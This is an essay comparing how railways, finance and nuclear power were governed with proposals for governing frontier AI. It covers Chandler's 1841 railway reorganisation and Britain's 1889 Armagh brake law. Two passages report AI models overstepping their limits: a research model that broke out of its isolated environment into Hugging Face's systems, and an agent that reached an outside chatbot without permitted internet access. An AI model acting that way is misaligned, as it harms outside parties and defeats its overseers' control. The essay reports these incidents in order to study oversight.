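# Railways, Finance and Nuclear Power as Precedents for Governing AI

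## Why AI policy borrows from older industries

AI governance consists of the laws, public agencies, company practices and outside checks that people use to try to keep artificial intelligence safe and accountable. Most debate about it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them. No country has long experience of governing these systems, so lawmakers, company heads and scholars have looked to industries that alarmed earlier generations. Trains collided, banks collapsed, stockbrokers cheated their clients, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Managers and officials could not cope with these dangers, so people built new institutions: railway inspectorates, capital rules for banks, a brokers' organisation that disciplines its own members, and a corps of nuclear inspectors paid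 by the nuclear companies.

AI policy borrows from older industries partly because they have already had their accidents, and historians can see how people responded and how it turned out. With a new technology, that knowledge often comes late. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can seldom foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage the effects easily. The history of older industries could help with this problem, but it may not be evidence about AI.

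### What an argument from analogy claims

The reasoning is that an institution worked in an older industry because of certain features of that industry, and that frontier AI shares those features, so a similar institution should work for it.

In the United States, a new airliner design cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it, and flying has become very safe. Anyone who infers that AI models should pass similar tests is assuming that certification contributed to this safety record, and that better engines or the airlines' fear of bad publicity do not explain all of it. They are also assuming that whatever made certification effective has a counterpart in AI. Its effectiveness may depend heavily on engineers knowing what makes a wing fail, and on the aircraft in service having the same design as the one the examiners tested. Most similarities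 between airliners and AI models, such as their high development costs, matter little to this comparison.

A reformer can also copy an institution's function without copying its form. Independent testing before release could be provided by a federal agency with its own staff and statutory powers, like the FAA, but also by a private laboratory with a government licence or an insurer that refuses to cover untested products. Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives a reason to think the form matters too. He wants an industry-run body to oversee AI. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency every advantage he sees in such a body, including the freedom to pay engineers roughly $1 million a year, but he argues that in practice Congress does not write such statutes. If he is right, people who want the function have to accept it in a form that legislators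 are willing to provide.

### Four tools of governance

The agencies and associations that fill the history of these industries relied on four tools, usually in combination.

Rules are requirements written in advance for every firm of a given kind, such as a duty to fit a certain brake or to hold a certain amount of capital. A regulator (a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for an industry) can check a specific rule with little effort, but it is hard to know beforehand what to require. Amodei reports that Anthropic has met this problem repeatedly in its own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list, he writes, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort (plainly a rough figure), while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

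Supervision is the continuing inspection of a firm by officials who can demand information and changes. A bank examiner who distrusts the way a bank measures its risks can press for a remedy before any loss occurs. Supervision requires officials who know the business nearly as well as the people running it and who do not gradually adopt the firm's point of view. Regulatory capture is the usual term for a regulator coming to serve the firms it oversees.

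Under self-regulation, a body run or funded by an industry sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without a government regulator above it. Thomas describes the stronger American version, in which membership is compulsory, the industry funds the body, and a government agency can direct or veto its actions. Congress has used this version for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. Insiders know where the dangers lie and can write rules quickly, but they also have obvious reasons to make those rules lenient.

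Under liability law, a court makes a firm pay for harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying makes firms careful. Nobody has to predict the accident, which is an advantage with a new technology. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns and has insured, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at preventing the largest harms.

### Who builds frontier AI, and who can constrain it

Six American companies signed an accord on AI with the White House on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia. Christian Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In early December the signatories agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an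 internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Alina Maria Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledge on board oversight is looser still, since the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

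California, New York and Illinois have gone further, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys these laws. Illinois also requires developers to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own policies. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reports that Congress had stalled on a federal law and that the president had ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome".

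Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

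Washington has no such office, but it has still stopped models from reaching the public. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the two and a half weeks of negotiation that came next, with no established rules or procedure, and OpenAI's subsequent decision to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted. The government could stop a release but had no settled way of deciding when to do so. Proposals for new institutions soon followed.

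### Competing analogies in 2026

Amodei's essay argues for using aviation as a precedent. He had previously favoured transparency laws because he thought nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. By June he thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had made that clear, and he called for binding regulation. He wrote that the best analogy "at the current stage" was to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", products that are essential to the economy but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly.

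Amodei's scheme would apply to models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would have to test each one for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter a release that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei cites the FAA as his precedent, mainly for its testing function and the state's power to block a release. He leaves open whether the testing would be done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

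Other company heads chose other precedents. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers with industry funding and government oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans and found them similar in substance, since under all of them outsiders would test frontier models before public release. The choice of precedent still matters because the plans differ on who has the final word. Amodei would give it to the government from the start. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory, and Altman would have an American-led international forum certify countries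 as well as companies.

Opponents of regulation also use analogies. The Trump administration resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs. In August the investor David Sacks made another such comparison, reported in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV is the state motor-vehicle office, which Americans associate with long queues. Amodei wrote on X that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down. His own comparisons also included cars, but he had safety in mind rather than queues.

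These comparisons have had some effect on policy. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The comparisons also come from interested parties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a certification process, and start-ups mostly do not, so critics cited by Axios fear regulatory capture. That concern is a reason to check the history independently of the people citing it, though their plans could still be right.

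### Two surveys of the precedents

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She found them by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for keywords, and by checking reference lists. She sorted the works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

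Many of these papers reject copying any single institution whole, and several propose combining functions from different bodies. Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. It also provides examples of what fails, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way of locking in American dominance.

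This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but weaker support for any particular policy. A vocabulary helps people state a proposal and a precedent for bold thinking helps them get a hearing, but neither is a reason to expect the proposal to work. The sample also favours the analogy, because Hatz left out works that discussed it without engaging a nuclear case and works that made no recommendations. Authors who think the comparison worthless were therefore unlikely to be among the 43, though she cites such critics separately.

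Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, but also because they differ in useful ways.

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Both civilian and military uses? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical parts that governments can control? |
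|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so as time passed | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer leaves AI out of this classification because his answer depends on how the technology develops. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are minimal, loose, consensus-based standards bodies like the internet's would be enough. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, he looks to genetic engineering, where researchers in the 1970s agreed to pause some experiments while they worked out precautions. He warns against following the encryption precedent, because American export controls failed to stop the spread of cryptographic software and created a conflict between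 national security and commerce.

The export-control order of June 2026 complicates that warning. It took effect overnight because Anthropic had not released its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Encryption software had escaped control because people passed it on to one another. The encryption precedent probably still holds for models whose weights anyone can download, but it fits closed models badly. Vermeer also wrote in August 2024 that there was no consensus on AI's risks. Two years later, the heads of three leading companies agreed at least that outside testing was needed, which is some movement towards the shared norms he thought successful governance requires.

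### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Both surveys use "nuclear" broadly, which hides a distinction between weapons and civilian power that matters for AI. Vermeer's nuclear history is almost entirely about weapons: the bomb, the IAEA, the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, and controls on missiles and fissile material. In Hatz's review, only the area of domestic safety regulation deals mainly with power stations and comparable civilian industries. She describes this area as relatively new and draws on about seven works to discuss it.

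Nuclear power regulation aims to prevent accidents, which operators also want to avoid. The state licenses each plant, sends inspectors and settles in advance who will pay for damage. Nuclear weapons policy aims to prevent deliberate acts, usually by governments, through treaties, deterrence and inspectors who account for fissile material. Writers who draw on nuclear power propose measures such as a duty on AI developers to show that risks lie below a set threshold, near-miss reporting, or compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm. Those who draw on nuclear weapons tend to propose limits on the supply of advanced chips, or threats against a rival's data centres.

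In his essay, Amodei compares today's AI to aircraft, where the regulator's main concern is accidents, but he expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need harsher measures. Frontier AI may well present both problems at once, since a model can malfunction and a criminal can misuse it.

Physics alone never determined where peaceful use of nuclear technology ended. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises centered on disagreement over that boundary, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The IAEA grew out of an American offer to share civil nuclear technology. In Röhrlich's view, we can learn from history but can't use it as a blueprint.

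### What to ask of a precedent

Applying Röhrlich's caution means asking the same questions about railways, banks, brokerages and nuclear reactors before drawing lessons from them.

The first question to ask of each precedent is what failed. A collision may come from a careless driver, a timetable or a company in which nobody was responsible for the whole line, and each diagnosis points to a different reform. The second question is what people built in response, and which of the four tools it used. The third is whether it worked and, if so, why. Accident rates often fall for several reasons at once, so people may credit an institution with an improvement that came from better brakes. The last question is what drawbacks the response had, including expense, delay, the competitors it kept out and any loss of independence among officials.

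## The Western Railroad collision of 1841 and the first corporate managers

On 5 October 1841, two passenger trains of the Western Railroad, a Massachusetts company, had a head-on collision on a single track. According to the business historian Alfred Chandler in *The Visible Hand* (1977), the collision killed a conductor and a passenger and injured seventeen people. Later railway disasters killed many more, but Chandler singled this one out because the company responded by creating what he considered the first American business structure in which full-time salaried managers held formally defined posts.

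When the trains collided, the company had been running one continuous railroad of more than a hundred miles for about three weeks. The eastern half, ending at the Connecticut River in Springfield, had opened in October 1839. According to *Western RR* (Twain's Geography), the company opened the western half, through the Berkshire Hills, in pieces from May 1841 and closed the last gap in the mountains on 13 September. The railroad also had no telegraph, since Samuel Morse did not open his first American line until 1844, so news of a late train could travel no faster than another train.

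The company acted partly under outside pressure. Massachusetts owned shares in the Western and had lent it much of its capital, and the legislature opened an investigation. A committee of the company's directors then drew up a new plan of operation. As Chandler describes it, the plan split the line into geographical divisions. Each had one officer responsible for the movement of trains, another for the track and a third for the locomotives, and all of them reported regularly to headquarters in Springfield. The company fixed its timetable and gave conductors written instructions for delays and breakdowns. Nobody could change a meeting place until headquarters knew that everyone concerned had received and understood the change.

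### One late train on a single track

Suppose a single track runs 24 miles east from station A to station B, with a siding halfway, at M, where one train can wait while another passes. All trains run at 24 miles an hour. An eastbound train leaves A at 9:00 and a westbound train is due to leave B at the same time, so they should pass at M at 9:30.

One morning the westbound train leaves B at 9:20, and only the people at B know it. The eastbound conductor reaches M on time, finds nobody there, waits ten minutes, concludes that the other train has broken down, and sets off at 9:40. By then the westbound train has covered eight of its twelve miles to M, so the trains are four miles apart. Closing at 48 miles an hour, they collide at 9:45, two miles east of M.

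One conductor assumed that the other train would wait for him, and the other assumed that he had no train left to wait for. Neither was reckless, and on most days either assumption would have been harmless.

A rule about who waits removes the guessing. If westbound trains always have priority, the eastbound train must stay at M until the other has passed. It leaves at 9:50, twenty minutes late, and nobody is hurt. The rule works without any communication, provided both conductors know it. But if the westbound engine really has failed at B, the eastbound train could wait at M all day. A company can soften the rule by letting the waiting train go after a set time and forbidding the late train to enter the section after that. Safety then depends on watches and small margins. At Valley Falls, Rhode Island, in August 1853, a conductor took an excursion train onto a single-track section with four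 minutes to spare when the timetable required five, and fourteen people died.

The telegraph allowed railroads to be both safe and flexible. Suppose the westbound train will leave B an hour late, at 10:00. Under the waiting rule, the eastbound train would stand at M until 10:30. A dispatcher who learns of the delay by telegraph can move the meeting to B instead. He holds the westbound train there and sends the eastbound train on. It arrives at 10:00, and neither train loses any more time. But B must confirm that the westbound train is stopped before he releases the eastbound one, or a single lost message could lead to a collision. The Western's 1841 rule on confirming changes guarded against the same mistake.

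Railroads put such instructions in writing. In describing operations on Connecticut's Housatonic Rail Road, Richard C. Malley explains that a "train order" stated what a particular train could do between two points, and might require it to meet another train at a named place before either went on.

### McCallum's New York and Erie

The New York and Erie was several times as long as the Western's line in Massachusetts, and Daniel McCallum, its general superintendent in 1855, thought the length changed the nature of the job. He wrote in his report that year that the superintendent of a fifty-mile road could attend to everything in person and get by with a poor system, but that the superintendent of a five-hundred-mile road could not.

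McCallum drew what historians generally recognise as the first formal organisational chart. The historian Caitlin Rosenthal, cited in Slate's *The First Modern Organizational Chart Is a Thing of Beauty* (2014), explains that the telegraph had made a complex railroad more confusing to run because it produced so much new information. News of trouble down the track could prevent a wreck, but only if it reached somebody whose job was to act on it. On the chart every employee had one immediate superior, and McCallum insisted that orders pass through that person. Division superintendents had authority over daily operations in their own territory. Superiors received hourly telegraph reports of where trains were and daily reports from conductors and station agents.

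McCallum also used the reports to judge his managers. One measure was the cost per ton-mile, meaning the cost of moving one ton of freight one mile. A division that spends $6,000 to produce 400,000 ton-miles has a cost of 1.5 cents per ton-mile, while one that spends $9,000 to produce 450,000 has a cost of 2 cents. Such comparisons were less reliable than McCallum believed. He thought they would show unmistakably which officers were fit for their posts, but the second division may have steeper hills, and the first may be saving money by neglecting its track. Its manager would then look efficient while making an accident more likely.

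The workforce did not see the information system as neutral. Engine drivers on the Erie struck twice over McCallum's disciplinary rules, and he left the company in 1857.

### Chandler's thesis and its critics

Chandler built a general theory on cases like these. Canal and turnpike companies rarely ran the boats or coaches that used their routes. A railroad company owned the track and ran the trains, so it had to coordinate every movement closely to prevent collisions and freight backlogs. In Chandler's account, this need produced the salaried manager, the division and the regular statistical report, which industrial firms later adopted. Two decades after Chandler's book, John noted in the survey *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents* that historians had widely hailed it as a landmark but seldom examined its influence systematically.

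One difficulty is that early railroads may not have needed efficiency to survive. The accounting historians Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve pointed out in 2005 that many made easy returns without it, and argued that their managers built such elaborate structures to control labour. The Erie strikes fit that explanation but do not rule out Chandler's, since the same rule can discipline drivers and keep trains apart.

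Richard White's *Railroaded* (2011) is a more direct attack. White studied the lines built across the American West after the Civil War and found that the corporations behind them were both modern and disorderly. Promoters built many of the lines ahead of any real demand, loaded them with debt and made fortunes from the financing while the railroads went bankrupt. The managers' letters are full of feuds, bad information and ignorance of their own costs. These letters are better evidence of how the companies worked than an organisational chart, which shows how somebody wanted a company to work. But these companies were later and more speculative than the Western or the Erie, so White's findings count more against the claim that good management spread than against the claim that the Western and the Erie invented something useful.

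Mark Aldrich shows in *Death Rode the Rails* (2006) that American railroads remained more dangerous than British ones for generations. He traces much of the difference to construction, since American companies built long, cheap, single-track lines for light traffic. *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, a document in the published records of Congress, counts 163,171 people killed and 1,190,125 injured on American railroads over twenty years around the turn of the century. Half a century after McCallum, an average of more than 8,000 people were still dying on the railroads each year.

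Even the cheap remedies spread slowly. At Revere, a few miles from Boston, an Eastern Railroad express ran into a standing train on 26 August 1871 and killed about thirty people. According to an account quoted in US Deadly Events' *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station*, the company ran its single-track Saugus branch wholly by schedule, and several stations on it had no telegraph office. Trains waiting for the branch had disrupted the whole evening's traffic. American Heritage mostly blames the rigid thinking of the company's officials, from the president down. The collision happened in the state where the Western had reorganised thirty years earlier, and two decades after the Erie had begun to direct trains by telegraph.

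The 1841 plan was a sensible answer to the problem that caused the crash, but nobody can show how many lives it saved, because the Western had not run its full line long enough before the collision to allow a comparison. Other companies were also free to ignore the plan.

### Who can halt work at OpenAI

OpenAI has also been changing its lines of authority after an accident. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, one of its research models broke out of its isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

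OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September, contains the clearest statement of who may stop a training run. A team that wants to start or continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) must first argue in writing that the run is safe. 卜 describes the next steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the team must reply. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety argument and for the handling of any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges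 a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published the guidelines.

The individual veto resembles the rule about which train waits at the siding. When the leaders disagree, the run stops without their first having to settle who is right. The named leader also resembles McCallum's superintendents, although OpenAI judges that leader on safety and McCallum judged his superintendents partly on cost.

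OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers the later steps. The Japanese newspaper report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages. In research, staff train and test a model in isolation. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. In external deployment, customers get it. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The review before staff use matters a good deal because OpenAI regards that step as a major change in risk, and because the public would never see a model that failed the review.

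Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group may recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees the decisions. Because the group can only advise, this arrangement is weaker than the veto in the September guidelines.

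OpenAI also changed its reporting lines in July, merging safety and research under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could let safety staff learn earlier what researchers are doing. It could also weaken the veto if a head of safety has to use it against their own boss.

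The legally responsible parties are companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's transparency law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. The Western went further in one respect by naming an officer for each stretch of line.

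### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

An incident on 20 September tested the system while OpenAI was still building it. An agent working on a training task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while staff looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

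The eleven-day pause is good evidence that the company can stop valuable work on its own initiative. The first few hours are less reassuring, because detection was fast and most of the delay came after a person had started looking. The staff may have needed that time to understand what they were seeing, but on a railroad a delay like that would raise McCallum's question of whether the person who got the news had the authority to act on it. OpenAI has since described a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the wait after an order but doesn't reduce the time people take to give one.

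Internal reporting also depends on employees being willing to deliver bad news. In October, a week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, the three wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that the company had been improvising its policies on contact with outside investigators, that they had followed the norms of the time, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal and does not prove that OpenAI punished dissent. But staff who believe it did may report less, whatever the reason for the firings. OpenAI's November document could help, because it lets any employee propose that the company disclose an incident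 and has the Safety Advisory Group settle disagreements.

### Whom an accident hurts

The Western's directors had strong reasons to prevent another collision. Within days, the head-on crash had wrecked the company's engines, blocked its only track, killed customers and drawn the legislature's scrutiny. When a company suffers the damage from an accident that quickly, its managers will often fix the cause without a regulator telling them to.

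Most people who died on American railroads were not in that position. Of the 163,171 dead counted in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, 101,629 were neither passengers nor employees. Of these, 86,733 were trespassers, many probably walking along the tracks. Such deaths delayed few trains, and the courts expected railroads to take little care to protect trespassers. The comparison needs some caution, because keeping people off thousands of miles of open track was also much harder than writing a rule about sidings. Even so, a company could become very good at avoiding collisions while barely reducing the largest group of deaths.

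AI companies face both harm that disrupts their own work and harm that falls mostly on outsiders. The July escape hurt an outsider, but it also compromised OpenAI's own research systems and knocked out an internal service, which is partly why the company found it. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with the technical skill to complain. In that respect the case was close to a railroad collision, and the internal reforms came within weeks. A criminal who uses a released model to attack a hospital does not disrupt the developer's work. OpenAI searches for such users after release, but it has to look for the damage, and the hospital suffers most of it.

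This problem is worse when the potential accidents are larger. The Western reorganised after an accident that killed two people. OpenAI's governance framework covers severe harms, including single incidents that kill more than fifty people or cause $1 billion in losses, and nobody would want a company to have to learn from incidents like these. The internal safety teams that six AI companies have promised the White House may well catch failures that their employers have reason to fear, but the railroad record gives much less reason to rely on them for harms that fall mainly on strangers.

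## British railway inspectors and the Armagh disaster of 1889

Britain involved public officials in railway safety almost from the start. Under the Railway Regulation Act of 1840, companies had to notify the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, before opening a new line and after any accident that caused serious injury. The department sent inspectors, usually army officers from the Royal Engineers, to examine new lines, and from 1842 it could postpone an opening that an inspector thought unsafe. Inspectors also visited crash sites, questioned staff and published their view of the causes, although Parliament did not give them formal powers of inquiry until 1871.

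Once a line was open, an inspector could do little except advise the company. He could tell it that a different signal or a better brake would have prevented a collision, and newspapers and members of Parliament could repeat the advice, but the company was free to ignore it. This arrangement lasted nearly fifty years.

### Lock, block and brake

By the 1870s the inspectors were pressing above all for interlocking, the block system and continuous brakes, which railwaymen called "lock, block and brake".

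On many early lines, station staff let a second train follow the first after a fixed number of minutes. They knew when the first train had left but not where it was, so if it broke down, the second could catch up with it before anyone behind knew. The block system separates trains by distance instead. The company divides the line into sections, with a signalman at each end and a telegraph between them. Before letting a train in, the signalman at the near end asks the one at the far end whether the section is clear. The far signalman agrees only if the whole of the previous train has passed him, which he checks by looking for the lamp on its last vehicle.

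Interlocking prevents mistakes at junctions. A signalman uses levers to work both the signals and the points, which are the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. If the levers move independently where a branch joins a main line, a tired signalman can signal two trains towards the same piece of track. Interlocking connects the levers mechanically, so the branch signal can show "proceed" only when the points are set for the branch and the main-line signal is not showing "proceed".

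With continuous brakes, the driver can brake every carriage from the engine. In the simple vacuum version, the engine sucks air out of a pipe running the length of the train, and the vacuum applies the brakes. If the pipe comes apart, the vacuum is lost and the brakes stop working. In the automatic version, the engine maintains a vacuum to hold the brakes off, so if the train divides by accident, air rushes into the broken pipe and applies the brakes, stopping the train.

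### The runaway train

On 12 June 1889 a Methodist Sunday school set off by train from Armagh, in the north of Ireland, for the seaside at Warrenpoint, 24 miles away. More people came than the Great Northern Railway of Ireland had expected. The station master used all fifteen available vehicles, although the driver's instructions were to take thirteen. The driver, who had never driven the route before, objected and then gave way. He also turned down an offer to have the next regular train's engine push from behind. About 940 people were on board. The staff had locked the compartment doors to keep out anyone without a ticket, a practice the inspectors had advised against since the 1840s.

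The line climbs steeply for two and a half miles out of Armagh, and the train stalled about 200 yards short of the top. James Elliott, the general manager's chief clerk, was on board and took charge. He decided to take the front five vehicles on to the next station, Hamilton's Bawn, and come back for the other ten.

The train had simple vacuum brakes, which released on the rear carriages when the train was divided. A hand brake in the rear van and some stones under the wheels then had to hold ten vehicles on a slope of 1 in 75. When the driver tried to start, the front portion rolled back a foot or so and bumped the rear portion. The wheels rode over the stones, the hand brake did not hold, and the ten vehicles ran down the hill towards Armagh.

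The regular train was already coming up. The rule at Armagh was to wait twenty minutes before sending a fast train after a slow one, and the twenty minutes had passed. The excursion had climbed at about 10 miles an hour and the regular train was doing about 25, so Elliott had only about eleven minutes after stalling before the next train reached him. The regular train's driver saw the runaway from some 500 yards and had slowed almost to a stop when it hit his train at perhaps 40 miles an hour, less than a mile from the station. About 80 people died and 260 were hurt, and around a third of the casualties were children.

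Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, the Board of Trade's inspector, put most of the blame on Elliott, who could have stayed where he was and asked the regular train's crew for a push. In Hutchinson's trials on the same hill, a similar engine pulled a similar train up at about 15 miles an hour, and one van's hand brake, properly applied, held ten carriages even after a bump. A better driver or a more careful guard might have prevented the disaster. Hutchinson still concluded that automatic brakes would in all probability have prevented it, because they would have gripped the rear carriages as soon as the crew parted the brake pipe, whatever mistakes anyone made afterwards.

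The block system would have prevented the collision at a later stage, because the signalman at Armagh would have held the regular train until the excursion had cleared the section. The runaway carriages would not have hit a train on the hill, but they would probably have run on into the station, so the block system alone might not have saved everyone. Interlocking would have made no difference, because nobody at Armagh set a signal or points wrongly.

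### Eleven weeks to a law

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that he would make automatic brakes compulsory if the inquiry found that they would have prevented the collision. Hutchinson reported on 8 July. The government's first bill also dealt with the couplings on goods wagons, so that workers would no longer have to step between the wagons to join or separate them. Companies and their allies disputed that part, and parliamentary time was short, so the government replaced the bill with a narrower one. This kept the protection for passengers but dropped the clause for railway workers, who died one or two at a time.

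The Regulation of Railways Act came into force on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It let the Board of Trade order every passenger railway to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes by a set date. The brake clause specified what the brakes had to do, such as apply themselves if the connection failed, and let companies choose the make.

The historian Jack Simmons wrote that the companies obeyed grudgingly, and that serious accidents from inadequate braking then ceased in Britain. His verdict is easiest to accept for brakes, because it is clear how an automatic brake stops a divided train. But changing brake systems also created dangers. In March 1890 an express ran away into Carlisle and killed four people because its engine could work both kinds of vacuum brake and the driver had confused them. The block system also still depended on signalmen's memory.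 At Quintinshill in 1915, signalmen forgot a train standing outside their own box, and more than 200 people died in Britain's worst railway disaster.

### Was the advice worth the wait?

This history can be read in the inspectors' favour. Parliament could legislate in eleven weeks because the inspectors had spent decades working out what to ask for. The act included interlocking, though it had no bearing on Armagh, which shows that MPs were drawing on earlier accidents as well as the latest one. Persuasion had also achieved a good deal by then, since figures that Hicks Beach gave the Commons imply that about three-fifths of English passenger carriages already had automatic brakes. An earlier law might also have been a worse one. The brake that failed at Armagh was a continuous brake, and a statute of the late 1860s requiring "continuous brakes" could have led companies to fit that type to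 every train in the country.

The other reading starts with the Great Northern of Ireland's own record. Eleven years before Armagh, two parts of one of its trains separated and collided. Hutchinson investigated that accident too, and told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company replied that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake and had not made up its mind. In 1889 the company was still using that brake, and it worked 23 of its 518 miles of line by the block system. In all of Ireland, one engine and six vehicles then had automatic brakes. An inspector had complained in 1880 that most of the principal companies had resisted the Board's advice on brakes for more than twenty years, and that the Board had no legal power to enforce it.

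Both readings are partly right, but for different years. In the 1860s the inspectors were still learning which devices worked, and the companies ran useful experiments because they were free to choose their own. By 1878 Hutchinson had seen the failure and identified the remedy. From that year companies also had to file regular returns on their brakes, so Parliament knew which of them were lagging. The inspectors learned little more about divided trains over the next decade, before about 80 people died at Armagh in 1889.

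Companies argued that the state should leave the choice of brakes to them, and many inspectors and officials had long accepted their reasoning. If the state chose the brakes, a company could respond to a crash by saying it had followed orders, and officials who had approved the equipment would be judging their own work. John Brunner, a chemical manufacturer and Liberal MP, argued in the 1889 debate that passengers would be safer in the long run if the people who understood railways best kept the choice, under pressure from public opinion.

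The worry about blurring responsibility is reasonable, but the aftermath of Armagh suggests that there was little of it to blur. The inquest jury found six people culpably negligent, among them Elliott, the driver and both guards. One jury could not agree about Elliott, another acquitted him, and the prosecutors dropped the remaining cases. No finding is reported against the senior managers who had kept the simple brake after Hutchinson's warning. Injured passengers could sue the company, but that prospect had not led it to replace the brake in eleven years. The brake clause also met part of Brunner's objection by specifying performance, since the companies still had to find and maintain equipment that worked.

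### California's reporting law

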